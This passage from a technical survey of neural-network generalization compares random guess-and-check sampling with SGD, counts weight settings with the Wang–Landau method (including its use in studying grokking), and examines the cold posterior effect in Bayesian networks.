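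Exact samples take a lot of compute. Coin flips would label $n$ images from two classes correctly with probability $2^{-n}$, which is one in 65,536 for 16 images and one in 4.3 billion for 32. Networks do somewhat better or worse than coin flips, but the compute needed still grows exponentially with the number of images, so the experiments use tiny training sets.

### Two meanings of the volume hypothesis

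Chiang and colleagues explain the success of random guessing by the volume hypothesis. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) quote the original statement of the hypothesis, which suggests that networks favour good solutions because these lie in larger basins (regions of low loss) than bad ones.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) define the hypothesis differently, as the claim that among all weights with zero training error, those with low test error fill a large total volume. They point out that Scherlis and Belrose study the volume of basins of low training error, which one can measure around a single trained network.

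How well guess and check generalizes depends on the total prior probability of the good basins compared with the bad ones. The bad basins can have the larger total even if each is smaller than any good basin. Suppose one good basin has prior probability $10^{-9}$ and a million bad basins have probability $10^{-12}$ each. The good basin is a thousand times as large as any bad one, but the bad basins have a total probability of $10^{-6}$, so guess and check ends in a bad basin 99.9% of the time.

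Pakman and colleagues also doubt that volume explains anything by itself. Changing the correct labels outside the training set can turn a solution that generalizes well into one that doesn't, even though its weights stay the same. They regard the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of the network's preference for simple functions. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, reach a similar view by experiment. They reproduced the results of Chiang and colleagues when they replaced cross-entropy with squared error, but not when they replaced the usual network with an "unbiased learner". They conclude that the way weights encode functions matters more than the loss.

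### Random guessing on a few images

Chiang and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights, on 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. For guess and check, they drew each weight uniformly between $-1$ and $1$. The same network can fit the training images perfectly and misclassify 10,000 test examples. Guess and check still reached test accuracy similar to SGD's and much better than that of linear models.

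Guessed networks generalize similarly to SGD-trained networks only when their training losses are the same. In slides on the paper, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would do "much much better" without this restriction, because most networks that guess and check finds have higher losses. If trained and guessed networks with equal loss generalized equally well, SGD's advantage would come from a shift towards lower losses, and a single function of the loss might be enough to correct the posterior.

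For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues used other gradient-free methods, such as Pattern Search, which changes one weight at a time. The resulting networks also generalized about as well as those trained with SGD. But these methods start from one setting of the weights and improve it step by step, so they don't sample the posterior, and the researchers say these runs do not directly support the volume hypothesis.

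Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that SGD had started from unsuitable weights. Their main test used 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7, with 2,000 networks for each method. With weights between $-1$ and $1$, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. With Kaiming initialization, a standard method that gives smaller weights to neurons with more inputs, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess and check stayed about the same.

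The scale of the weights affects SGD but not guess and check, because these ReLU networks have no bias terms. Multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number multiplies the outputs by the same number, which leaves the predicted labels unchanged. SGD, however, depends on the slope of the loss. For cross-entropy with two classes, if the output for the correct label exceeds the other by $m$, the slope with respect to $m$ has size $1/(1+e^{m})$. That is 0.27 at $m=1$ and 0.00005 at $m=10$. A network with large weights therefore almost stops learning once its labels are right, even if an image lies very close to the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. Smaller weights let SGD keep increasing the distance between the images and the boundary, called the margin.

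This resembles the perceptron example, where the result of training depended on whether it stopped at the first fit. It also suggests that the choice of likelihood may cause part of the gap. Guess and check accepts any network that labels the training data correctly, however small the margin, while cross-entropy rewards larger outputs for the correct label. A posterior with cross-entropy as its energy and a limit on the size of the weights might also favour large margins, even without SGD.

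Two further experiments by Peleg and Hein are evidence against the uncorrected posterior. In the first, they stopped SGD after one epoch, when its losses were comparable to those of guess and check. The SGD networks still had better average test accuracy at the same loss, so a correction that depends only on the loss would be incomplete on this task. In the second, they started SGD from networks found by guess and check. Training improved the test accuracy of almost all of these networks and brought them to about the same level as networks trained from ordinary random weights. If the posterior were the stationary distribution of SGD, further training would not have changed the average accuracy.

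### How to compare losses across widths

The raw loss can't be used to compare networks that already fit the data, because scaling up their weights in the same way can bring it as close to zero as one likes. Chiang and colleagues therefore divided the network's output by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms. A layer's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

Peleg and Hein accept dividing by the Frobenius norm when comparing networks of one architecture, but object to it when comparing networks of different widths. A $k\times k$ identity matrix leaves every vector's length unchanged, but its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{k}$, which is 2 at width 4 and 4 at width 16. Dividing by this norm therefore makes the wider layer's output half as large, even though both layers are equally steep. Peleg and Hein instead estimated the margin by dividing by the steepest slope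 of the output that they found at any training or test image.

Chiang and colleagues reported that wider networks generalize better under guess and check, but this result depends on how the loss is normalized. Peleg and Hein saw the same improvement at a fixed value of Chiang and colleagues' normalized loss, and found that accuracy fell with width when they fixed the slope-based loss instead. They based their main findings on average test accuracy, which requires no normalization.

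### Width and depth

For those averages, they used up to 32 training images from MNIST and up to 24 from CIFAR-10, where the task was to tell birds from ships. They tested LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet (a network whose layers have shortcut connections). For each method and training set size, they collected 100 networks that fit the training images, and they repeated everything on four different sets of images.

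| Change to the network | Accuracy of guess and check | Accuracy of SGD | Probability that a guess fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider | about the same | higher | about the same |
| Deeper | lower | about the same or lower | lower |

As networks got wider, SGD's accuracy rose but the posterior's hardly changed, so the correction to the posterior has to grow with width. The one exception was LeNet on CIFAR-10, where guess and check improved slightly up to a third of the original width. Even the narrowest network has weights that generalize well, since SGD finds them with 400 training images. With only a few images, SGD finds them less often than it does in a wide network.

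Depth affected both methods similarly, and Peleg and Hein attribute its harm to the architecture. They also infer from the lower probability of fitting that deeper networks compute more complex functions. That inference is less secure, because a network that nearly always gives every image the same label would also rarely fit a training set with two classes, although its functions would be very simple. Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth hurts on larger datasets, where deep networks are known to do well.

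The surviving part of the volume hypothesis is still surprising, since a network with thousands of weights and no optimizer reaches 82.8% accuracy after 16 examples, far above the 50% expected from coin flips. The evidence is less favorable to the claim that SGD's own bias is secondary, because replacing guessing with well-initialized SGD reduces the error from 17.2% to 3.7%. Mingard and colleagues had found a much smaller gap on MNIST with 10,000 images, though they used an infinitely wide network to approximate random guessing. Pakman and colleagues propose that the size of the training set explains such disagreements.

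### How many examples a random guess needs

A random network that fits the training data can do well on new data because guess and check chooses from a limited number of hypotheses. Suppose each guess has probability $p$ of computing the target function, which gives the correct label for every input. Reaching the target takes $1/p$ guesses on average, and guess and check stops there if it hasn't already, because the target fits any training set. The guesses don't depend on the data, so one could write them all down beforehand. The procedure therefore amounts to choosing from a list of about $1/p$ hypotheses fixed in advance.

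A hypothesis with an error rate of at least $\epsilon$ fits $n$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^n\le e^{-\epsilon n}$. The probability that any bad hypothesis on the list fits them is therefore at most about $e^{-\epsilon n}/p$, which falls below 1 when

$$n>\frac{\log(1/p)}{\epsilon}.$$

If $p$ is one in a million and the tolerated error is 0.1, this gives $13.8/0.1$, or about 138 examples. At that point the bound on the probability of failure is still about 1, so a guarantee requires more data. For a list of exactly a million hypotheses, about 30 further examples would give 95% confidence. The actual length of the list is random and depends on the training set. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that the following number is enough for an error below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$:

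$$n>\frac{\log(1/p)+3\log(2/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

With $\delta=0.05$, the confidence term adds 111 examples, for a total of 249. Reducing $p$ to one in a trillion would add only 138 more, but the expected number of guesses would increase a millionfold. Guess and check can therefore need little data and still be too slow to be practical.

The result also proves the claim about totals for targets that are not too improbable. If $p$ is one in a million, $\epsilon=0.1$ and there are 1,000 training examples, a corollary by Buzaglo and colleagues implies that, for nearly all training sets, networks with at least 10% error make up about a millionth of the posterior.

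A prior without an inductive bias makes $p$ far too small for the formula to be useful. For example, a uniform prior over the Boolean functions of seven variables gives each function a probability of $2^{-128}$. The formula then requires 887 examples, even without the confidence term, although only 128 different inputs exist.

The argument is closely related to the bound that uses the marginal likelihood $P(S)$, which is at least $p$ because any network that computes the target also fits the training set. Using $p$ instead of $P(S)$ requires some assumption about the target.

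### Targets that a narrow network can compute

Buzaglo and colleagues assume that a narrow teacher network produces all the labels. They ask how often a wider student network with random weights computes the same function as the teacher. To answer this by counting, they let each weight take one of $Q$ values, including zero, with equal probability.

Take two layers without bias terms, $d_0$ inputs, $d_1^*$ hidden neurons in the teacher and $d_1$ in the student. The student computes the teacher's function if $d_1^*$ of its neurons copy the teacher's and the others have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of those other neurons can be anything, because nothing they compute reaches the output. Only $d_0d_1^*+d_1$ weights need a particular value, which gives

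$$p\ge Q^{-(d_0d_1^*+d_1)} .$$

With 100 inputs, 3 teacher neurons, 1,000 student neurons and 256 possible values per weight, 1,300 of the 101,000 weights are fixed. The bound on $\log(1/p)$ is about 7,200, so an error of 0.1 requires about 72,000 examples plus the confidence term. A bound that counted every possible student would require 5.6 million examples. Random guessing would still be impractical, because the bound on $\log(1/p)$ corresponds to about $10^{3131}$ guesses.

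Equal probability for all weight settings gives functions very unequal probabilities. A function that needs few neurons leaves most of the weights free, and each free weight multiplies the number of settings that compute that function. In deeper networks, the student network must also have zero weights on the connections from its spare neurons to every copied neuron in the next layer. Buzaglo and colleagues reduce the number of zeros needed by giving each neuron a scaling factor, so that a single zero can turn it off.

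The proof relies on discrete weights, because an exact copy has probability zero when weights are continuous. Buzaglo and colleagues covered continuous weights in two-layer networks by assuming a margin, and Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended the result to deep ReLU networks. They show that the function stays nearly the same when each weight varies within a small neighbourhood. If a network of width $w$ and depth $d$ explains the data, a random network of width $W$ and depth $D$ that fits the data has an error rate of at most about $wdWD/n$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For $w=5$, $d=3$, $W=100$ and $D=10$, the numerator is 15,000, while the larger network has more than 90,000 weights.

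Madhow and Wang also allow some labels to be wrong. They show that networks can fit these labels without becoming wrong everywhere by constructing a small network that adds narrow spikes at the mislabelled points. If a fraction $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, their bound on the error approaches roughly $W\eta$, where $W$ is the network's width. At width 100 the bound is informative only if well under 1% of labels are wrong, so it is of little use for the experiment in which Mingard and colleagues randomized 20% of them.

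These results put upper limits on the error of guess and check. They rely on an assumption about the target that nobody has verified for photographs, and they do not cover SGD. The error itself may not rise with width even when the upper limit does.

### A case where width hurts and depth helps

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved results on both sides of the question for matrix factorization, a standard simplified model of a neural network. The task is to recover an unknown matrix from a few measurements, each a known weighted sum of its entries. The model is a product of several weight matrices, with or without a nonlinear function between them. Its width $k$ is the size of the inner dimensions, and its depth $d$ is the number of matrices. Guess and check repeatedly draws all the matrices at random until their product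 agrees with the measurements to within a tolerance.

The experiments used $5\times5$ matrices and 15 measurements. Such a matrix has 25 entries, so the measurements leave ten degrees of freedom undetermined. A rank-one matrix, in which every row is a multiple of the same row, has only nine degrees of freedom, so 15 suitable measurements can identify it if the learner is biased toward low rank.

The effect of width is easiest to see with two matrices, $U$ and $V$, and no nonlinear function. An entry of their product is

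$$W_{ij}=\sum_{l=1}^{k}U_{il}V_{lj}.$$

If $k=1$, the product always has rank one, and its entries constrain each other strongly. As $k$ grows, the entries approach a joint Gaussian distribution, just as the outputs of a wide network do. Different entries are uncorrelated because the weights are independent with mean zero, and uncorrelated jointly Gaussian variables are independent. In the limit, the 15 measurements therefore carry no information about the ten remaining directions, and a guess that fits them does no better in those directions than one made without data. Alexander and colleagues prove that the advantage from fitting the measurements shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{k}$.

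Gradient descent can avoid this because it doesn't sample the wide model's prior. Madhow and Wang cite earlier work in which gradient methods preferred low-rank solutions for certain losses. In the published version, Alexander and colleagues say theirs is the first canonical case where guess and check is provably worse than gradient descent.

Greater depth makes the prior itself favour low rank. Each random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and multiplying many matrices compounds these differences. For a product of $5\times5$ matrices with independent Gaussian entries, the second-largest stretching factor shrinks relative to the largest by about 13% per matrix on average. After 50 matrices the ratio is typically below a thousandth, so the product is almost rank one. If the target also has rank one, almost every guess that fits the measurements is close to it. In their theorem,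 the probability of a bad result falls at a rate of $1/d$. Guess and check got worse with width and better with depth in their experiments, which used eight trials, consistent with both theorems.

Peleg and Hein found neither effect on images. Their wider networks did no worse under guess and check, and their deeper networks did worse. The kernel of the infinitely wide network probably explains the result for width. In the matrix model, the covariance between unrelated measurements goes to zero as width grows. In an ordinary image network, the outputs for two similar images remain correlated at any width, so fitting one still helps to predict the other. The matrix theorem for depth requires the target to match what products of many random matrices converge to. The task of telling a bird from a ship may not match a deep random network in this way, and 24 images are too few to make up for the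 mismatch.

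## Counting solutions by their test accuracy

Guess and check takes too long with more than a few dozen training images. For larger training sets, researchers have used a method from statistical physics that estimates how many weight settings of each kind exist.

### The density of states

Suppose every weight is either $-1$ or $+1$, so that $N$ weights have $2^N$ settings. The density of states $g(A,Q)$ is the number of settings that label $A$ training examples and $Q$ test examples correctly. For continuous weights it is a volume instead of a number, and its logarithm is the entropy. With $D$ training examples and all settings equally likely,

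$$P(Q|S)=\frac{g(D,Q)}{\sum_{Q'}g(D,Q')}$$

is the probability that guess and check stops at a network with test score $Q$. This is the Bayesian posterior again, sorted by test accuracy. It is coarser than the posterior over functions because all functions with the same accuracy fall into one cell. If we sort by training loss $L$ instead of training accuracy, multiplying $g(L,Q)$ by $e^{-L/T}$ gives the Gibbs measure at any temperature $T$, so one table covers all of them.

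Filling in the table requires no training but does require the test labels, so the method cannot predict a network's accuracy on an unknown task.

There are too many weight settings to check one by one. *Density of states in neural networks* (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a perceptron with 100 binary weights, which has about $1.3\times10^{30}$ settings. At one per nanosecond, checking them all would take more than $10^{13}$ years.

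### The Wang–Landau algorithm

The physicists Fugao Wang and David Landau published their algorithm in 2001. It is a random walk through the weight settings that favours rare cells over common ones. If $g$ were known, one could visit each setting with probability proportional to $1/g$ of its cell. A cell with $g$ settings would then have a total weight of $g\times 1/g=1$, and the walk would spend equal time in every cell, however rare. Since $g$ is unknown, the algorithm builds up an estimate during the walk:

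1. Set the estimate of $g$ to 1 in every cell, the count of visits to 0, and a modification factor $f$ to $e$, about 2.718.
2. Propose a change, such as flipping the signs of a few weights, and compute the new training and test accuracy.
3. Accept the change with probability $\min(1,\,g_{\text{old}}/g_{\text{new}})$.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current cell by $f$ and add one visit to its count. After a rejection, the current cell is still the old one.
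5. Once the histogram of visits is nearly flat (for example, when every cell has at least 80% of the average count), reset the counts to 0 and replace $f$ with its square root.
6. Repeat until $f$ is so close to 1 that further visits hardly change the estimate.

If three cells contain a million settings, a thousand settings and one setting, uniform random draws would find the last cell about once in a million tries. Once the estimates are correct, the walk accepts only one in a thousand proposed moves from the second cell to the first, and every proposed move in the other direction. At the start, when all estimates are equal, the walk spends most of its time in the largest cell. Each visit raises that cell's estimate and makes the next return less likely, which corrects the error. Large values of $f$ produce a rough estimate quickly, and small values then refine it.

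The result is a set of ratios, which Mele and colleagues, who counted settings by training error only, turned into absolute numbers by covering the whole range and requiring the total to be $2^N$. Test labels affect which moves the walk accepts, but they do not inflate the test accuracy of a typical solution, because the final estimate corrects for how often the walk visited each cell.

Wang–Landau molecular dynamics is a faster version for continuous weights. It treats the weights as the coordinates of particles and the current estimate of the entropy, $\mathcal{S}=\log g$, as their potential energy. The particles move under the force $-\nabla\mathcal{S}$, with friction and random kicks that keep them at temperature 1. For a fixed $\mathcal{S}$, the stationary distribution is a Gibbs measure with density proportional to $e^{-\mathcal{S}}=1/g$, the same target as before. Because the force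 is computed from the network's gradients, the method can handle far more weights than random flips can.

### Typical networks compared with trained ones

In an early experiment on a very small problem, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) trained networks with layers of six or eight neurons to tell apart the two arms of a spiral, given 20 points from each arm. It also used the original Wang–Landau algorithm to calculate the equilibrium test accuracy, which is the volume-weighted average over all weight settings with a given training loss. Networks trained with Adam reached 71% to 78%, while the equilibrium accuracy at the same loss was 83% to 87%. Adam did worse than the typical solution in all eight comparisons, by 9 to 12 percentage points.

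Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended this to four tasks with the molecular-dynamics method, keeping the weights inside a box so that the volumes were finite. The tasks included the spiral, MNIST and regression, with test loss replacing accuracy for regression. Typical states with low training loss often did at least as well on test data as trained networks, which they call the high-entropy advantage. On MNIST, typical states had a test accuracy of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for trained networks. Ordinary networks easily exceed 95% on MNIST, so this comparison is weak evidence about well-trained image classifiers.

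The largest network, with about a million parameters, appears only in a test of width on the spiral task, where Adam was the baseline. The advantage shrank as the layers got wider and was gone at width 1,000. Connecting two layers of that width takes a million weights, so the largest network is the one that showed no advantage. The journal version, *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (*npj Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), also describes the advantage as more pronounced in narrower networks.

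The box also matters because it serves as the prior. With 200,000 weights, doubling each weight's range multiplies the box's volume by $2^{200{,}000}$. Almost all of the new volume consists of settings with larger weights, so the box's limits largely determine how large a typical network's weights are. A trained network can differ from the typical one simply because it started from smaller weights, as Peleg and Hein found when they changed the initialization.

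### Grokking as the relaxation of a glass

In grokking, a network fits its training data quickly but generalizes only after much further training. The standard example is modular arithmetic, where a network receives two numbers $x$ and $y$ below 67 and has to output a result such as the remainder when $x+y$ is divided by 67. The network trains on about half of the 4,489 possible pairs.

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, mapped the entropy of a one-layer transformer on three such tasks. They trained the network with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights at every step. On $x+y$ and $x^2+y$, training reduced the loss first, and test accuracy rose only later. Yet at low training loss, the states with the most volume generalized well. On the third task, $x^3+xy^2+y$, the trained network never generalized. The states with the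 most volume failed there too, although some rarer ones reached about 20% accuracy, against 1.5% for random answers. The volumes therefore correctly distinguished the two tasks that the network could learn from the third.

Counts of solutions by test accuracy do not predict when a network will generalize. A procedure that stopped at the first epoch without training errors would return a memorizing network, although such networks occupy a tiny share of the volume at that loss. The correction to the posterior is then very large, and it shrinks as training continues. In the MNIST experiments of Mingard and colleagues, by contrast, training for 64 extra epochs made little difference.

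Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel had earlier described grokking as a first-order phase transition, like the freezing of water, in which a system has to pass through improbable states to get from one stable state to another. On the entropy map, these states would appear as a dip between low and high test accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found no dip, and the equilibrium accuracy changed continuously with the loss. They conclude that generalization is delayed because AdamW lowers the loss so fast that the network gets stuck in a memorizing state, where the gradients are small and it barely changes. They compare this to a liquid that cools too fast for its molecules to arrange themselves, which becomes a glass and then relaxes very slowly.

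The missing dip is weaker evidence than it looks, because the map reduces hundreds of thousands of dimensions to two. Neighbouring cells can contain networks that are far apart in weight space, so a particular memorizing network may still face a barrier. Zhang and colleagues also note that Rubin and colleagues used other architectures and data, which may explain the disagreement. According to *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026), Xu and others were still describing grokking as a phase transition that year.

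A rival explanation for the delay is that the network first fits the data with large weights, and weight decay then slowly shrinks them until the network generalizes. Fixing the overall norm of the weights at 30 largely removed the delay and brought AdamW close to the equilibrium curve. The glass account would predict this, but the rival explanation also predicts the shorter delay.

Zhang and colleagues built an optimizer, WanD, to separate the two. It runs Wang–Landau dynamics on the training loss alone. The network trained with WanD generalized after about 2,000 steps, roughly as many as with AdamW, but with almost no memorizing phase, and its weight norm rose to about 175. Small weights are therefore not necessary for generalization on this task. They could still explain why AdamW generalizes late, since WanD moves through weight space differently. WanD has also been unstable near generalization,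 and its reported results cover only arithmetic.

The glass account has since led to two experiments in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The first measured how far the weights moved in each 20-epoch window. The distance fell about a hundredfold in the first 100 epochs and another hundredfold by epoch 10,000. The second added tiny random noise to copies of a network made at different points in training. Copies made at the start drifted apart, while copies made after 100 or 1,000 epochs stayed nearly identical for a long time. Glasses show a similar dependence on age. But any converging optimizer slows down and becomes less sensitive to noise, and in the first experiment the movement kept shrinking after the network had generalized.

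Their intervention is more informative. When training became too rigid, they swapped randomly chosen weights within each layer, which substantially shortened the delay. Adding large random noise had a similar effect. Neither method gives the network information about arithmetic, so the result makes sense if generalizing solutions take up most of the available space and the main obstacle is moving through it.

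Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *The Grokked Illusion*, tested the prediction that a network in a large region of good solutions should keep its ability when further training moves its weights. They trained two networks to memorize 500 additional examples. Both networks started with perfect test accuracy and the same weight norm, but one came from AdamW and the other from the high-entropy states.

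| Additional examples | Test accuracy on the original task, AdamW | Test accuracy on the original task, high-entropy network |
|---|---|---|
| random | about 75% | about 95% |
| $x^2+y$ modulo 37 | about 84% | above 98% |
| $x+y$ modulo 37 | about 97% | about 100% |

The high-entropy network did better even though its weights moved further in most layers. But each column comes from a single starting network, with the later training repeated ten times. The AdamW network also started at a training loss of about 0.14, against 0.37 for the other, so the two networks differed in more than entropy.

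### Binary networks with up to 600 images

Typical solutions beat trained networks in Yang and colleagues' experiments but not in Peleg and Hein's. Pakman and colleagues tested whether training set size explains the difference, using 30, 300 and 600 training images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, divided equally among the ten classes.

All weights were $-1$ or $+1$. The base network had one convolutional layer followed by two fully connected ones, with 75,958 weights. A deeper version had a second convolutional layer, and a wider one had twice as many hidden neurons and 151,862 weights. Each step of the walk flipped three to nine weights. To save computation, the count covered only settings with at most five training errors and test accuracies within a window ten percentage points wide that included the peak. Several walkers explored overlapping parts of this window and occasionally exchanged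 networks. The longest run still took 645 hours, nearly four weeks.

The number of fitting networks falls off steeply on both sides of the peak, so a random draw almost certainly lands close to it. Pakman and colleagues therefore took the location of the peak as the accuracy of random sampling. For comparison, they trained networks with BinaryConnect, which keeps a continuous value behind each binary weight and updates that value with the gradient. They combined it with Adam and used either the whole training set at each step, which they call gradient descent, or small batches, which they call SGD. These are the results for the base network and full-batch training, with the last column calculated from the accuracies:

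| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.73 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 1.99 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.17 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.61 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.39 |

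Wider networks did better under random sampling in five of the six comparisons and about the same in the sixth. Peleg and Hein had found hardly any effect of width, and Zhang had found that wider networks had worse typical solutions on the spiral. Width therefore has no consistent effect on the posterior's accuracy across these experiments.

### Does the optimizer's advantage shrink with more data?

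Pakman and colleagues conclude that it generally does. The accuracy gap supports this, since it is smaller at 600 images than at 30 for every architecture, on both datasets and with both kinds of training. Between 300 and 600 images, however, the gap sometimes grew. For the deeper network on MNIST, it rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points with gradient descent and from 6.5 to 7.1 with SGD. On Fashion-MNIST with SGD, it rose from 7.3 to 8.4 points for the base network and from 6.1 to 6.8 for the deeper one. These increases may be noise, because the trained networks' accuracies varied by several points in most of these cases.

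A larger problem is that a gap in percentage points tends to shrink whenever both methods improve. If two error rates fall from 40% and 20% to 10% and 5%, the gap drops from 20 points to 5, although one learner still makes twice as many errors as the other. Measured by the ratio of errors, gradient descent's advantage on MNIST was larger with 600 images than with 30. With 30 images, random sampling made 1.73 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.17 times as many. The ratio was also higher with 600 images for the deeper and wider networks.

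On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell for all three architectures, but in the base network most of the fall came between 300 and 600 images, where gradient descent did not improve. The batch size also matters. If SGD is the comparison, the ratio for the base network on MNIST falls from 1.62 to 1.54 and then to 1.37. The claim that the advantage shrinks therefore holds for the gap, but whether it holds for the ratio depends on the dataset and the optimizer.

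The correction to the posterior depends on how improbable the trained network's accuracy is under random sampling, so neither measure is itself the correction. Near its peak, $\log g$ is approximately a parabola, and at a distance $d$ from the peak it is lower by about $\tfrac12\kappa d^2$, where $\kappa$ is the curvature. Pakman and colleagues found that the curvature increased with the size of the training set in every case. If $d$ halves while $\kappa$ quadruples, the trained network is just as improbable as before. We can't tell from their counts whether this happens, because in 15 of the 18 comparisons gradient descent's accuracy was more than ten points above the peak and so outside the window.

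The size of the training set may also not explain why the earlier experiments differ. Even with 600 images, gradient descent and SGD beat random sampling in every comparison, so the results come close to those of Yang and colleagues but don't reproduce them. In Zhang's spiral networks, the typical solution was already better than the trained one with only 40 training points. That case doesn't settle the question, because 40 points cover a spiral in the plane much more densely than 30 images cover the ten digits.

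The studies also differ in the condition they set on the training data. Yang and colleagues compared networks at a given low loss, which favours solutions that classify the training examples with a wide margin. Pakman and colleagues, like Peleg and Hein, accepted any network that labelled the training examples correctly. Varying the loss and the number of examples separately could distinguish between the two explanations.

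Six hundred images are 1% of the MNIST training set, and nobody knows whether the trend continues to 60,000. Binary weights also limit the comparison because every setting of them has the same norm, so neither the scale of the initial weights nor slow weight decay can affect the final networks the way they do in ordinary training.

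## Temperature as a correction to the posterior

On small sets of images, networks trained with gradients were more accurate than random samples from the posterior. Lowering the temperature $T$, which favours weights with lower energy, might close this gap in accuracy. A posterior with $T \neq 1$ is called tempered, and one with $T<1$ is also called cold.

There are two ways to temper. If $L(w)$ is the loss summed over all training examples and $\varphi(w)$ is the prior density, one can raise either the whole posterior or only the likelihood to the power $1/T$:

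$$p_{\text{full}}(w)\propto\big(e^{-L(w)}\varphi(w)\big)^{1/T},\qquad p_{\text{lik}}(w)\propto e^{-L(w)/T}\varphi(w).$$

At $T=1/4$, both formulas count every training example four times. The first also sharpens the prior.

Suppose a model has a single weight, with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 1. The data are four measurements of the weight, each with noise of variance 1, and their average is 1. The inverse variances of the prior and the data add, so the posterior has variance $1/(1+4)$ and mean $4/5$.

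| Distribution | Mean | Variance | Mean as $T$ goes to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior, $T=1$ | 0.80 | 0.20 | – |
| Likelihood and prior tempered, $T=1/4$ | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Likelihood alone tempered, $T=1/4$ | 0.94 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

Full tempering narrows the distribution around the same peak. Tempering the likelihood alone also moves the mean towards the value that fits the data best. But with a Gaussian prior, full tempering with prior variance $s^2$ gives the same distribution as likelihood tempering with prior variance $Ts^2$. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (Noci, Roth and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats the two as practically equivalent when researchers also search over many prior variances.

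### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled the posteriors of two finite networks. One was ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, and the other combined convolutional layers with an LSTM to classify IMDb film reviews. For each prediction, they averaged the class probabilities of several sampled networks. Such averages usually predict better than the individual networks in them, so one would expect them to do well against a single network trained with SGD.

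Their sampler follows a Langevin equation with momentum $m$ and friction $\gamma$:

$$dw=m\,dt,\qquad dm=-\nabla U(w)\,dt-\gamma m\,dt+\sqrt{2\gamma T}\,dB_t .$$

Here $U(w)=L(w)-\log\varphi(w)$, and the stationary density of the weights is proportional to $e^{-U(w)/T}$. To save computation, Wenzel and colleagues estimated the gradient on batches. They repeatedly lowered the step size to zero and recorded a network at the end of each cycle, when the simulation was most accurate. The CIFAR-10 run lasted 1,500 epochs and produced 27 networks.

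At $T=1$, the average of these networks reached 88.2% test accuracy, compared with 92.2% for a single SGD network. Accuracy improved markedly below $T=0.1$, and even at $T=10^{-4}$ the average did better than the SGD network. This improvement at temperatures below 1, called the cold posterior effect, also appeared on the film reviews, where the best temperatures lay between about 0.01 and 0.2.

The comparison with SGD on images is somewhat uneven, because Wenzel and colleagues tuned SGD separately and gave it a penalty on squared weights with a coefficient of 0.002. Their prior, a Gaussian of variance 1, corresponds to a coefficient of only about 0.00001 with 50,000 examples. SGD and the sampler therefore had different energy functions, besides exploring them differently. This doesn't affect the improvement from cooling, which was measured by comparing the sampler with itself at different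 temperatures.

An inaccurate sampler could also produce the effect. To check this, Wenzel and colleagues compared their sampler with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives the weights a random momentum and follows their motion using the gradient on all the data. It then accepts or rejects the end point according to the error in the total energy, which removes the bias from finite step sizes. They drew a small network from the prior and used it to label 100 training points, so that $T=1$ had to be the best temperature on average. On networks with one to three layers of ten neurons, the two samplers agreed closely, and both gave the best predictions at $T=1$.

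This rules out a basic flaw in the faster sampler, but a 20-layer network could still be harder to sample. In other checks on the large networks, the momenta had the distribution expected at $T=1$. Changing the batch size between 32 and 256 did not remove the effect on CIFAR-10, and neither did extrapolating to infinitely many sampled networks.

### Full-batch sampling without augmentation

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) applied Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to similar networks at full scale. The CIFAR-10 run used 40,960 images and 512 of Google's TPU chips. Each sample took 70,248 gradient steps and about an hour, and the whole run used more computation than 60 million epochs of SGD.

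At $T=1$, the average over posterior samples reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for a single SGD network and 88.5% for an average over 50 SGD networks. On the film reviews, Izmailov and colleagues tried six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and $T=1$ gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood.

The main reason for the different result on images is data augmentation, in which training uses randomly altered copies of each image. Wenzel and colleagues had used it, while Izmailov and colleagues had not. To isolate its effect, Izmailov and colleagues ran the earlier study's own code with and without augmentation. They also varied the normalization, the way the network rescales its internal signals:

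| Normalization | Augmentation | Accuracy at $T=1$ | Accuracy at $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
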